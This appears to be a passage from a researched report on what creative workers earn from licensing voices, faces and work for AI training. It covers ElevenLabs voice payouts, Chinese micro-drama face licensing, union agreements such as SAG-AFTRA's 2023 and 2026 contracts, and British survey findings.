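ElevenLabs, which sells AI speech, lets people license digital replicas of their voices to its customers. A speaker supplies at least 30 minutes of clean recordings, according to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs. The speaker then chooses a price tier, the uses to allow and a notice period of up to two years for withdrawing the voice. According to Music Business Worldwide, the speaker earns money each time a paying subscriber uses the voice, which is a residual like Carroll's commission.

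ElevenLabs began paying people for the use of their voices in February 2024 and had paid out $1 million by that October. ElevenLabs (2026) reported a total of $11 million by November 2025 and more than $22 million six months later, so it paid as much in those six months as in the previous 21. Over 10,400 people now earn money from their voices there.

If everyone who earns money from ElevenLabs had shared its latest $11 million in payouts equally, each would have received about $1,060 in six months, or $176 a month. Carroll's commission of over $4,500 a month is more than 25 times as much. At $11 million every six months, ElevenLabs would pay out $22 million a year, enough to give 733 people $30,000 each. Those 733 people would be 7 percent of earners, and the other 93 percent would receive nothing.

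The actual payments are certainly unequal, although ElevenLabs doesn't publish a median. Novyny.LIVE's *Some AI voice "donors" receive up to USD 10,000 per month* dates from when the total was about $5 million, so the best-paid speakers may earn more now. If 50 people earned $10,000 a month, they would receive $500,000 of a monthly total of about $1.8 million, and the others would average about $129.

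ElevenLabs describes four successful speakers in an announcement inviting readers to license their own voices, so these speakers aren't typical. Jessica Anne Bogart, an actor in animated series, has earned more from the company's voice marketplace than from her previous five years of acting. She was the first professional actor to join under her real name, and customers who found her there have also hired her for live recording sessions. Simon Patrick earns a full-time living from a voice called Christopher, and his daughter's voice, called Amelia, earned enough for her to leave her day job.

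These accounts are good evidence that voice residuals can support someone, but weaker evidence that they can support displaced voice actors, since only Bogart had been a professional voice actor. Patrick came to ElevenLabs to turn his daughter's novels into audiobooks, which would otherwise have cost more than $3,000 each to produce. Another of the four, Brad Barlow, is a radio host with 20 voices on the platform. He also uses marketplace voices for the station's commercials and promotions, the kind of work that voice actors used to be paid for.

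Independent authors can now produce a full-length audiobook with a marketplace voice for under $100. Even if ElevenLabs paid the speaker the entire $100, 300 audiobooks a year would have to use the voice for the speaker to earn $30,000. Ten conventional productions at $3,000 each would bring in the same amount, although part of that goes to studios and editors. Residuals can make up the difference only if lower prices lead to many more audiobooks and customers keep choosing the same voice.

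Customers can easily choose another voice by uploading a recording to ElevenLabs and searching for voices that resemble it. A speaker who selects a high price tier therefore competes with the closest match in the library, much as the two similar voices do in the economic example.

ElevenLabs offers the voices of celebrities such as Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey through a separate Iconic Marketplace, according to the research firm Sacra. A customer who wants Caine's voice has no use for a similar but unknown one. The fees aren't public. McConaughey is also an investor in ElevenLabs, so his reasons for taking part may differ from those of other performers.

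### Faces

Face licences show the gap between stars and everyone else more clearly. Many come from China's micro-dramas, series made for phones with dozens of episodes lasting a few minutes each. Tang (2026), in *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses*, interviewed Dai Zongqi, a 33-year-old actress with credits and a contract with a production house. She had not booked a job in weeks when a casting director offered her 500 yuan (about $74) to use her face in AI dramas for a year.

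Joey Wang, who became famous in the 1987 film *A Chinese Ghost Story*, licensed her face as it looked in her 20s and 30s to a video game company in July 2026. Media reports put the three-year deal at seven figures, presumably in yuan. Even one million yuan would be about 333,000 a year, more than 600 times what the casting director offered Dai. The contract limited how the company could use her face.

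Most faces sell by the project. Unknown performers receive 500 to 1,500 yuan and minor actors or influencers 3,000 to 5,000, according to Tang. A producer can also buy 50 faces for 10,000 yuan, or 200 yuan (about $30) per person, with permanent rights to use them in one drama.

These prices are low partly because live acting now pays so little. A producer told Tang that the company budgets only 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for the entire cast of some live-action dramas. If ten people shared 15,000 yuan, each would earn 1,500 yuan for the shoot, as much as an unknown performer can get for a face licence that requires no filming. To the lowest-paid actors, licensing their faces can therefore look like a reasonable alternative to the acting work that remains.

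The Next Web's *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces*, summarising an investigation by Rest of World, says that new Chinese platforms pay $15 to $700 for a likeness. On one of them, ActID, producers paid 99 to 500 yuan an episode, and the platform kept a tenth. Someone whose face appeared in every episode of a 60-episode drama could receive 5,300 to 27,000 yuan, or about $800 to $4,000. But producers had used only about ten of the roughly 300 faces offered on ActID, and at that rate most sellers would receive nothing.

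Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) found that users of several platforms earned little from offering their faces. Wang Jinlin, a model in Guilin, had offered hers on ActID since May and had received no requests by October. An AI production manager said companies mainly want celebrities and influencers. Some advertisements for the platforms had promised almost 2,500 yuan in three days.

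Most AI dramas in China use synthetic performers, a director told Rest of World, because buying a real face is optional and producers want to keep costs down. Companies released about 430,000 ultrashort dramas in the first eight months of 2026, and more than 90 percent were AI-generated. If each AI drama had licensed one unknown face for 500 yuan, sellers would have shared roughly $29 million, enough to pay about 1,400 people over those eight months at a rate of $30,000 a year.

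Some platforms try to stop prices from falling. New Claw, a former production house in Chengdu, sets a minimum of 500 yuan an image so that its users don't undercut one another. This is a small version of the collective bargaining that economists propose, and it has the same weakness, which is that producers can buy faces in a bundle elsewhere for 200 yuan each or generate a face that isn't a real person's.

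Sellers also give up some control over how their faces appear. When Dai asked for more time to review the contract for her 500-yuan offer, the director was indifferent. Alyssa Malchiodi, a business lawyer, warned AFP against "perpetual and irrevocable" terms that give a company unrestricted rights to a person's face and voice (*They sold their likeness to AI platforms*, The Star, 2025). In the United States, the actor Adam Coy reportedly received $1,000 for the use of his likeness. A low fee may not make up for the harm if the videos embarrass the seller or put off a casting director.

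Liu, a casting agent in Shanghai, advises established actors to be careful about licensing their faces, because the more they do it, the fewer real roles they get. Liu tells unknown performers to sell early, since they have little to lose and prices will drop once producers have enough faces. Selling early makes sense for each performer, but if everyone does it, prices drop sooner. Dai compared the result to a vegetable market without price controls.

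### Ordinary people as competitors

Professional performers also compete with people who have never worked in a creative trade. In March 2026 The Guardian reported on apps that pay up to $0.50 a minute for ordinary conversation. In return, users grant an irrevocable, royalty-free licence.

The top rate comes to $30 an hour, the same as in the listing offering voice artists $300 for ten hours of training audio. A trained voice artist with a home studio would have earned no more per hour than someone paid the top rate for chatting on the phone. A few jobs from large technology companies pay far more.

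Recorded conversation can't replace every kind of professional recording. An audiobook voice needs long, clean passages in a consistent tone, and a character needs acting. But a system that holds conversations has to learn how people hesitate, interrupt and change the subject, which untrained speakers do naturally. Professional training may be a disadvantage here, because actors tend to speak more clearly than the system's users will.

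### Whether prices are falling

No published series seems to track the price of one unit, such as an hour of speech or a one-year face licence, over several years. The available figures are mostly single offers from different countries, covering different rights. The Buenos Aires client's offer in 2023 came to a little under $50 an hour, and the apps that The Guardian described in 2026 paid at most $30. The client wanted scripted recordings and the apps wanted casual conversation, so the difference doesn't establish that prices fell.

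The two prices for books can't show a trend either, since HarperCollins sold a licence and Anthropic paid damages. ElevenLabs has the longest run of figures, but they are total payouts, which would rise if twice as many customers used its voices, even if the payment per minute fell by a quarter. The company's announcement gives no standard rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate is falling. The payouts show that demand for licensed voices is still growing, which counts against the view that this trade has already collapsed.

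The platforms in the Chinese face market are less than a year old. Liu arranges such deals, so the forecast that prices will drop is an informed opinion, but it isn't yet a measured trend. Stock photography therefore remains the best evidence of long-term price changes, and payments there have fallen.

### What it would take to earn $30,000

The table shows how much a person would have to sell at each price to earn $30,000 in a year before tax. It converts euros at $1.15 and yuan at $0.148. Where an intermediary's cut is unknown, the calculation leaves it out, so the real volumes would often be higher.

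A worker could earn some of these amounts for one year. An author with 12 suitable non-fiction titles could sell them all to one buyer, but would then need other buyers or new books. A worker using the conversation apps would have to record about two hours and 45 minutes of talk every day, assuming the highest rate and an app that keeps buying. Only the voice replicas can keep earning money from the same recordings without a newly negotiated sale.

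| What the person sells | Buyer and date | Reported price | Seller's share | Needed for $30,000 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training licence for a non-fiction book | Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 | Half | 12 books |
| Claim for a pirated book | Anthropic, 2026 | $3,127 | Half, by default | 20 books, once only |
| Training licence for a song | European music AI companies, 2024 | €0.30 to €2 | All | 13,000 to 87,000 songs |
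| Unpublished video | OpenAI and Meta, 2025 | $1 to $4 a minute | All | 125 to 500 hours |
| Voice replica | ElevenLabs customers, 2025–2026 | Average of $1,060 in six months | All | 14 times the average earnings |
| Celebrity's face | Chinese game company, 2026 | At least 1 million yuan for three years | All | One deal |
| Unknown performer's face, one project | Chinese drama producers, 2026 | 500 to 1,500 yuan | All | 135 to 405 projects |
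| Face in a bundle of 50, permanent rights | Chinese drama producers, 2026 | 200 yuan | All | About 1,000 dramas |
| Face, per episode | Producers on ActID, 2026 | 99 to 500 yuan | 90 percent | 450 to 2,300 episodes |
| Ordinary person's face, one short video | Chinese platforms, 2026 | About 100 yuan | About 70 percent | 2,900 videos |
| Actor's likeness | Deal reported for Adam Coy | $1,000 | All | 30 deals |
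| Ordinary conversation | Data-buying apps, 2026 | Up to $0.50 a minute | All | At least 1,000 hours |

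## Union agreements on digital replicas and AI training

A Hollywood union contract would give the Chinese actress Dai Zongqi much better terms than 500 yuan for a year's use of her face. A studio that used a digital replica of her would generally have to pay her at least the minimum daily rate for every day she would otherwise have worked. Unions of performers, writers and journalists have been negotiating similar terms with employers since 2023. The agreements differ in when they require consent, what a replica costs, whether anyone earns money from training data, and what a producer owes for casting a synthetic performer instead of a human.

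### The 2023 film and television contract

The American performers' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike for 118 days in 2023, then reached a contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the large studios and streaming services. According to SAG-AFTRA, 78.33 percent of voting members approved it. The contract contained SAG-AFTRA's first rules on AI, and the union's later agreements mostly build on them.

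SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide for members, explains that a producer needs an actor's consent to make a replica and to use it in scenes the actor didn't perform. The producer must describe the intended use in reasonable detail, and the actor must sign that part of the contract separately. Consent normally covers one film or series, and producers can make minor alterations without asking.

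Actors may have little choice about consenting to a digital scan. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* acknowledges that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to one. A star can probably decline and keep the part, but an unknown actor who wants a small role probably can't.

When a producer uses a digital replica, it estimates in good faith how many days the actor would have needed for the same scenes and pays for those days at the actor's own daily rate or the contract minimum, whichever is higher. If an actor who earns $2,000 a day would have spent three days shooting a storm scene, the producer pays $6,000, plus the residuals due for a performance in person. The actor gets nothing extra if the fee already agreed would have covered those three days.

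Two groups had weaker terms. Background actors were paid for the scanning session, and that payment also covered the replica's use in the same production, although the producer couldn't use replicas to avoid hiring them. Actors whose replicas came from outside the production, such as from a company that had already scanned them, had a right to consent and bargain but no minimum rate.

The actors' contract set no payment for AI training. The union told members that it couldn't get a ban on training because courts were still deciding whether training requires consent, and that the writers' and directors' unions hadn't won a ban either. The union kept the right to argue later that the companies need permission. The studios own the recordings of their actors' work, and nothing in the contract stopped them from training on decades of films without paying the casts.

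A studio that wanted to use a synthetic performer in a human role had to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain over what it would give in return. The union had no veto, as TheWrap's *What SAG-AFTRA’s Contract Gives — And Doesn’t Give — on AI Protection* pointed out. An individual actor had a claim only if the producer used the actor's name or features in a prompt and the result had a recognisable eye, nose, ear or mouth. The union hadn't yet decided who would receive any money a studio paid for using a synthetic performer.

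### Commercials: a price for synthetic performers

The 2025 commercials contract set the payment for using a performer's digital replica. Actors in American commercials earn a session fee for the shoot, use fees when the commercial runs, and holding fees while the advertiser keeps the right to run it. According to *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025), by DLA Piper, the law firm that led the employers' negotiations, a performer whose replica appears in a commercial receives 1.5 session fees, plus the same use and holding fees as for appearing in person. The producer needs the performer's consent, which can also cover later commercials for the same product line.

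If a synthetic performer appears on camera beside at least one human principal, the producer again owes 1.5 session fees, plus pension and health contributions. The money presumably goes to the union's benefit plans, since there is no performer to receive it. The producer also owes contributions on the use and holding fees that a human would have earned.

*SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Payment Structure* lists a session fee of $855.20 for an on-camera principal, so 1.5 fees come to about $1,283. If a commercial would also bring a performer $10,000 in use and holding fees, and the advertiser pays the discounted contribution rate of 19.95 percent, a replica would cost the advertiser about $13,500, including $2,250 in contributions. A synthetic performer would cost about $3,500, because the advertiser would still pay the $1,283 and the $2,250 but not the use and holding fees themselves. The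 payment therefore removes much of the saving on a commercial that runs briefly, but less of it on one that runs everywhere for a year.

The terms are looser for a commercial with no human performers, where the producer and the union negotiate a contribution, "if any". An advertiser that uses one human and three synthetic performers owes about $3,850 in session fees for the synthetic ones, but might owe nothing if it replaced the human too. Unless the union can negotiate a similar rate for fully synthetic commercials, the contract gives advertisers a reason to replace the last human performer.

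The contract also helps stop members from undercutting one another. SAG-AFTRA (2025) requires anyone who acquires the rights to a commercial to acknowledge a union rule that members may not let a replica of themselves perform in any field a SAG-AFTRA agreement covers unless the production is under that agreement. A member who follows this rule can't sell a cheap replica to a non-union advertiser, but a non-member can.

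### Video games and recognisable voices

Game performers approved a new agreement in July 2025, after striking for almost a year. Comics Beat's *Video game industry actors pass SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* reported that 95.04 percent voted in favour. The agreement requires specific written consent for replicas and, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, pays performers by the number of lines the replica speaks. Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay.

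By March 2025, the two sides had agreed on one payment at scale (the union minimum) for every 300 lines, or part of 300, of about ten words each, according to a comparison of their proposals published by SAG-AFTRA (2025). An example in the same document implies that scale was about $1,000. A replica that speaks 10,000 words would then earn the performer four payments, or about $4,000. The client in Buenos Aires offered about $52 for recording the same number of words.

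Some games now let players talk freely with a character that replies in real time in an AI-generated voice. Nobody can count the lines in advance, so SAG-AFTRA and the game companies negotiated over a flat fee. The companies offered a single payment of five times scale, while the union wanted that amount every year because some games run for a decade. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* reports a final minimum of 7.5 times scale, or around $7,500. If that covers a game's whole life, the performer would earn about $750 a year from a game that runs for ten years.

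These terms apply only if the result is "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) says that an AI performance with no identifiable performer appears to be exempt. In March the union had warned that this test could exclude voices blended from several actors, such as those of the ten actors who record for one speech model. It could also exclude many motion-capture performers, since audiences rarely recognise people from movements such as climbing a wall.

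The union's demands on movement were the closest it came to asking the game companies to pay for AI training. It wanted five times scale for each recorded session that a company didn't track, arguing that companies could use the recordings to build movement models and stop hiring performers. Under the final agreement, companies instead pay when they reuse a visual performance in another game, which seems nearer to the employers' proposal. For characters with no traceable link to any performer, the union asked only for a list, so that it could see how much work these characters replaced.

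Davis+Gilbert, which advises companies, expects more game producers to use replicas made from outside material, such as podcast interviews, because the parties can set the rate freely and the producer may save money. In most cases, the performer must still consent.

### Voice companies and record labels

SAG-AFTRA has won payment for training from smaller companies that need actors to make new recordings. In January 2024 it signed an agreement with Replica Studios, the text-to-speech company that the Vancouver actor Magee recorded for. Game Developer reported that the company must pay performers both for creating their replicas and for using recordings to train its general speech models. Permission to train lasts three years, and the company must delete a replica when the project or contract ends.

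The union later reached agreements with Narrativ, a marketplace through which advertisers license voice replicas, and Ethovox, which set out to build a speech model from union members' recordings. The Ethovox agreement gives performers session fees and a share of revenue while the model is in use. These deals cover AI training more fully than any of the union's large contracts, but there seem to be no published totals for performers' earnings from them.

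The difference arises because Replica Studios and Ethovox had no archive of union performances, while a film studio already owns its archive, so actors can't withhold it. A company that sells voices to game developers also benefits from being able to show that the actors agreed.

Record labels have accepted limits on replicas too. Under an agreement that runs until December 31, 2026, a label must get consent and pay at least a minimum amount before it releases a recording that digitally replicates an artist's voice. The agreement covers singers whose voices people can identify, and its definition of an "artist" includes only humans.

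### The 2026 film and television contract

In the spring of 2026, SAG-AFTRA renewed its contract with the studios without a strike. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reported that 91.42 percent of the votes were in favour, on a turnout of 19.25 percent. The contract runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030, a year longer than usual.

Before the negotiations, people expected the union to demand a "Tilly Tax", nicknamed after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Any producer using a synthetic performer would have to pay into a fund what a union member would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* quotes studio sources who called the idea a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

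The producers said they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They also have to show that it brings this value compared with a digital replica, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed what a human performer would have earned.

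The comparison with a replica matters more than the phrase itself. Suppose a script has a woman fall from a burning building, and the producer argues that the scene is too dangerous for any actor. The union can answer that a replica of an actor could fall just as safely. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, says there is very little difference between what replicas and synthetic performers can do, so the producer will rarely be able to show that the synthetic one adds much. If the actor would have needed four days at $1,300 a day, the replica costs $5,200 plus residuals. Using a synthetic performer to avoid that cost would mean about a month of negotiation and arbitration, and the producer could end up paying more.

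A producer has the best case for using a synthetic performer when the character is artificial, such as a talking computer program. For most human roles, the clause makes it safer to use a digital replica, which means paying someone, than a synthetic performer, which may mean paying no one.

The clause has weak points. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so the term's meaning will depend on the first arbitrators to apply it. A month's delay is a strong deterrent for a role worth $5,200 but a weak one for a leading role worth $5 million. Replicas of one actor could also appear in five productions in a week, while the actor can be on only one set at a time. If producers choose replicas of performers audiences already know, the clause will protect the total paid to actors better than the number of actors who get work.

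The new contract fills several gaps left in 2023. Producers must now pay at least the daily minimum for replicas from outside a production, plus residuals where a human would have received them. For films that begin shooting in July 2027 or later, a producer needs consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language. Producers can't use an actor's replica during a strike if the use would require consent and the actor could refuse to work.

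The studios agreed that if they sell an outside company a licence to train a public, commercial AI system on union performances, they will notify the union and, if asked, discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". They don't have to share the licence fee. They also don't have to give notice when they train their own models on the performances or license the performances to an affiliated company.

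Micro-dramas also remain largely outside the contract's minimums, so an AMPTP company that makes them can negotiate pay freely with each actor. Once a company goes beyond experiments, the union can ask to discuss standard terms, and if the talks fail, the union can publish recommendations. AI now generates most of China's ultrashort dramas, so actors may need minimums most in this kind of production.

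### Writers and journalists

Writers do not appear on screen, so their main question is whether they are paid when their work is used to train AI. The Writers Guild of America ratified a contract with the same studios in April 2026, by 4,282 votes to 456. The Guild's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* describes almost the same duty as the one in the actors' contract. Companies have to give written notice if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the Guild can ask to discuss payment. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* concluded that the contract would make selling scripts for AI training only slightly more onerous.

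Journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde have a firmer right to payment. The paper licenses its articles to AI companies, including OpenAI, and gives its journalists a quarter of the revenue. French law helped, because it already entitled journalists to an appropriate share of what publishers earn when online services reuse their articles. If the licences brought in €8 million a year and 500 journalists shared their quarter equally, each would receive €4,000.

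Sharing Le Monde's AI licence fees with its journalists requires only a known fee and an agreed list of recipients. It doesn't depend on whether readers can recognise anyone's style, or on tracing an AI system's answer to a particular article. The payments will stop if AI companies don't renew their licences, and journalists who lose their jobs may lose their share too if the newspaper divides the money only among current staff.

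### Germany and Britain

The actors' union BFFS, the service workers' union ver.di and the producers' association Produktionsallianz negotiated the German film agreement on AI, which took effect on March 1, 2025. It requires consent for replicas and payment for "fictitious shooting days", the same payment method as in Hollywood. Wolters Kluwer notes that an actor can't unreasonably refuse a replica for a dangerous scene, and that consent may be part of the general contract, whereas the American agreement requires a separate signature.

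Producers would rather pay by the time a replica spends on screen. Suppose a dinner scene takes a day to shoot and runs for two minutes, and one guest is visible for twenty seconds. Under the current method, the actor playing that guest earns a full day's pay for the use of a replica. Pay based on screen time might be a sixth of that. The parties agreed to keep the method under review.

Producers gained something from the agreement too. In Produktionsallianz's *Der KI-Tarifvertrag für die Film- und Fernsehbranche* (2025) ("The collective agreement on AI for the film and television industry"), the association's legal director said the agreement had averted a moratorium on AI, and the chief executive said it left room for cheaper production.

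The German agreement sets no payment for training. It requires a real person's consent for a synthetic performer only if that person's acquaintances would recognise them in the result, and producers don't have to notify or bargain with the unions about synthetic performers. German law protects performers more strongly than American law does, so the agreement had less to add on replicas. But when a synthetic performer resembles nobody, no individual has a personality right to enforce, so a union might have been most useful there.

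The agreement expired on June 30, 2026, and no successor seems to be public. Under German labour law, the terms of an expired collective agreement normally continue to apply to people already working under it until a new agreement replaces them. Actors are usually hired for one production at a time, so those who signed contracts after June may have to rely on copyright and personality law, or on terms they negotiate themselves.

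The British actors' union Equity is trying to establish a right to consent to digital replicas before a dispute over them forces a decision. In December 2025, its members voted overwhelmingly in an indicative ballot to refuse digital scanning, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026). Such a ballot shows employers how members feel but doesn't authorise industrial action. Equity wants a binding industry-wide standard that sets clear terms and fair pay for the use of actors' work, voices and likenesses.

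### How much money the agreements have produced

The table sets out the main terms. "Days" means the number of days that the actor would have worked in person.

| Agreement | Consent to a replica | Pay for a replica | Pay for training | Synthetic performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US film and television, 2023 | Yes | Days, plus residuals | None | Notice and bargaining |
| Replica Studios, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for up to three years | No known terms |
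| US commercials, 2025 | Yes | 1.5 session fees, plus use and holding fees | None in the employers' summary | 1.5 session fees beside a human; otherwise negotiable |
| US video games, 2025 | Yes, if identifiable | By the line, or at least 7.5 times scale for live speech | None, but some pay for reused movement | No known payment |
| German film, 2025 to 2026 | Yes | Days | None | Consent if a real person is recognisable |
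| US film and television, 2026 | Yes, including dubbing from 2027 | Days, plus residuals | Notice and talks | Only with "significant additional value" |
| Writers Guild, 2026 | Not relevant | Not relevant | Notice and talks | Not relevant |
| Le Monde | Not relevant | Not relevant | A quarter of licence revenue | Not relevant |

Many of these terms let an individual calculate what an employer owes, but outsiders can rarely find out what employers have paid. SAG-AFTRA valued the 2023 film contract at more than $1 billion in new pay and benefit funding, but that figure covers the whole contract, with no separate amount for replicas. No total for replica payments appears to be public. If synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the studios in 2026, the rules on them have probably raised little or no money in film so far. Their value lies in the work they may have kept for humans, which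 is even harder to measure.

The commercials contract provides the clearest basis for an estimate. If advertisers used synthetic performers beside humans in 10,000 roles a year, a payment of 1.5 session fees per role would raise about $12.8 million, or about $80 for each of SAG-AFTRA's roughly 160,000 members.

Money for the benefit plans may also not reach the people who lost the work. American performers and writers qualify for their unions' health plans by earning a minimum amount each year. An actor who loses all their commercial work to synthetic performers may fall below that threshold and lose coverage, while the payments help insure colleagues who are still working. The musicians' trust fund was also meant to benefit musicians collectively, but it paid for jobs that a displaced player could take.

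### Who is covered, and for how long

The agreements bind only the companies that sign them, so a non-union producer or a start-up that makes films without actors has no obligations under them. The video-game agreement covers nine named employers, and SAG-AFTRA has told members that it can't control companies with which it has no bargaining relationship. The union also argues against demanding a complete ban on AI because a ban might move production to those companies.

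A union's bargaining power depends on how much of the industry's output would stop if its members went on strike. If union productions made up 90 of every 100 new series on a streaming service, a strike would leave the service with ten. If AI and non-union productions grew to half of the total, a strike would leave it with fifty, and it could hold out for much longer. Studios are banned from using performers' replicas during strikes, but they can still buy synthetic productions elsewhere. The protection is weaker in video games, where performers can suspend consent to new material but can't withdraw a replica that already generates speech live in a game, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement*.

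Falling employment also weakens benefit plans funded by a percentage of pay. The Writers Guild says its health fund came under strain because the industry had fewer jobs and health care had become much more expensive. Under the 2026 contract, the companies' contribution rises from 13 percent of writers' earnings to 16.75 percent within two years. Even so, writers will have to pay a monthly premium for their own coverage as well as for their dependents. In July 2027, the earnings needed to qualify will also rise from 100 to 110 percent of a standard script fee, or $53,773.

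The Guild doesn't blame AI for the lost jobs, but AI could start the same process. A fund that needs $100 million a year breaks even if employers contribute 20 percent of a $500 million payroll. If the payroll falls by a fifth, the rate has to rise to 25 percent to raise the same amount. Each remaining job then costs employers more, which makes synthetic performers more attractive unless employers have to contribute for them too. Requiring those contributions could break this cycle, which is a better argument for them than the $80 a head they might raise.

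### Strong protections, unpaid training

SAG-AFTRA argues that its rules make replicas an unattractive way to save money, because a replica costs roughly as much in wages as the actor would have. The union's negotiators defended the 2023 terms as a foundation, saying that "if there's no language on the page, there's nowhere to start to build" (Los Angeles Times, *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections*, 2023). The 2026 contract gives the foundation argument some support, because the union narrowed the 2023 gaps or uncertainties over dubbing, replicas from outside a production and strikes without striking again. Crabtree-Ireland adds that companies are as unsure as actors about what an arbitrator would decide, which deters them.

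Critics of the 2023 contract, including the actor and filmmaker Justine Bateman, objected to its exceptions. Backstage's *Breaking Down the SAG-AFTRA/AMPTP Deal Summary* lists training synthetic performers on actors' past work among the uses that didn't require informed consent. Three years later, studios still don't have to pay actors for this training. The lack of payment also limits the value of the rules on replicas, because a model trained on thousands of unpaid performances can produce a synthetic performer who resembles none of the actors. The union can object to that synthetic performer in a studio film, but not in a non-union production that uses the same model.

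The critics are right about training. Actors are in the same position as session musicians, whose union can win a share of the income from old recordings only through its control over new work. The studios still need human actors and writers, but the unions' next chance to use that leverage in a full negotiation comes in 2030. Even a good outcome then would bring each person a modest sum. If the actors won a quarter of a $100 million licence, the same share as Le Monde's journalists, and 50,000 performers in the archive divided it equally, each would receive $500.

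## Surveys and first-hand accounts of selling data

The figure of $500 per performer is only an estimate, and it is hard to find out what creative workers have received for their data. Researchers have mostly asked them about lost work and worsening contracts. Most of what is known about their income from data comes from interviews with individual sellers.

### The CREAATIF surveys

For *Creative Industries and GenAI*, Katell, Aitken and colleagues (2025) asked British creative workers how generative AI had changed their jobs. Their project, CREAATIF, held three workshops with 52 freelancers in April and May 2024, followed by two online surveys. The first, from June to August, had 39 questions and 151 respondents, and the second, in October, had 15 questions and 132 respondents. The university's press release, *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI*, gives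 a total of 335 participants, including those in the workshops, but the percentages come from the 283 survey respondents.

Creative unions distributed the first survey, and three quarters of all respondents were union members. People who worry about AI had more reason to answer, which probably makes the losses look larger than they are. But people who had given up creative work and let their union membership lapse were unlikely to hear about the survey, so the sample may include too few displaced creative workers, whose losses are greatest.

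Of those who answered, 68 percent said generative AI had reduced their job security, and 55 percent said it had reduced their pay. Sixty-one percent of freelancers reported lower pay, compared with 30 percent of employees. Among translators, 86 percent felt less secure, although that is only about 33 people. One translator mostly corrected machine output and earned a third of what they had earned more than ten years earlier.

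However, about 31 percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, and the most common answer about contracts and commissions was that AI had barely changed them. These percentages don't measure how much income people lost, since a musician whose income fell by 5 percent and an illustrator whose income fell by 90 percent would both count as having lower pay.

Katell and colleagues also asked whether anyone had used the respondents' work to train AI. Only 5 percent knew that this had happened and had given permission, 30 percent suspected it had happened, and 33 percent didn't have enough information to say. The 5 percent would be about 14 people if all 283 answered this question, but it is probably closer to eight, because the shorter second survey covered only the effects of AI and the respondents' backgrounds.

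The researchers did not ask what each of the eight or 14 people was paid, and the group would have been too small to establish prices anyway. The study gives no figure for income from data licences. It does suggest that very few British creative workers were knowingly selling training data in 2024, at least among those the unions could reach. The trade has grown since then, as the rise in ElevenLabs' payouts to speakers shows.

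### Permission as a condition of work

Many creative workers permit AI use of their work without a separate payment. One workshop participant didn't want to sign contracts that allowed AI use but said, "I can't afford that loss of income all the time." German dubbing actors face the same choice with Netflix.

A voice actor in the workshops asked a client for a written commitment ruling out AI use. The client promised not to sell or clone the actor's voice but wouldn't put the promise in the contract, and after a long exchange it stopped replying. The actor later learned that the policy came from a much larger global brand that the client was working for, so the client had no power to change the terms.

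Other participants had no time to negotiate. A singer said that clients wanted demo recordings within hours, which left no chance to check the clients' AI policies. Another participant said that actors on a superhero film had to go into a room to be photographed, without explanation, and were not called back two days later. The participant suspected that the studio was using the pictures to generate crowds. This is unconfirmed, but the account shows how little some performers know about what they have supplied.

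In a survey by the actors' union Equity, which Katell and colleagues cite, 61 percent of respondents had signed contracts that let AI firms own their biometric data, such as recordings of their voice or face, and use it without limit. The percentage is so high that it may mainly describe members who had already done AI work. It is still compatible with the 5 percent in the CREAATIF surveys, since people can sign away rights without knowing whether anyone has used them.

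Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work, one of the organisations behind CREAATIF, said that contracts require workers "to surrender their data in ways which could see them displaced or devalued". Any payment these workers receive for their data is hidden in the fee for the job. Suppose a narrator is paid £400 under a contract with an AI clause. If the job would have paid £400 without the clause, the data sold for nothing, and if it would have paid £350, the data sold for £50. Finding out would require comparing fees for similar jobs with and without the clause, and no such comparison seems to exist.

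Some creative workers don't want to sell at any price. In the surveys, 56 percent said they would protect their online work from AI if they knew how. A few visual artists already used Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong things. Another 16 percent did nothing because they thought it would make no difference. This group might as well accept payment, since they expect companies to take the work anyway.

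### Writers and editors who train AI by the hour

Film and television workers have had particular reason to seek other income. According to Duke University, Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and production jobs fell by over 35 percent between October 2022 and February 2026. AI can't explain most of this, since the period includes the 2023 strikes and streaming services had begun to commission fewer series. Whatever caused the losses, they push people towards training AI. Priyadarshini describes executives as well as writers and editors quietly taking this work to make ends meet.

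Companies that produce training data have also sought out journalists. Nieman Lab found job advertisements from Appen, Data Annotation and Scale AI that listed journalists as preferred candidates, often alongside editors and technical writers. Joe Osborne, a Scale AI spokesperson, said journalists made "great general contributors" because they write and understand text well, and that remote, flexible work suited them. One reporter who had worked for Meta told the Reuters Institute that AI models depend on humans as a car depends on fuel.

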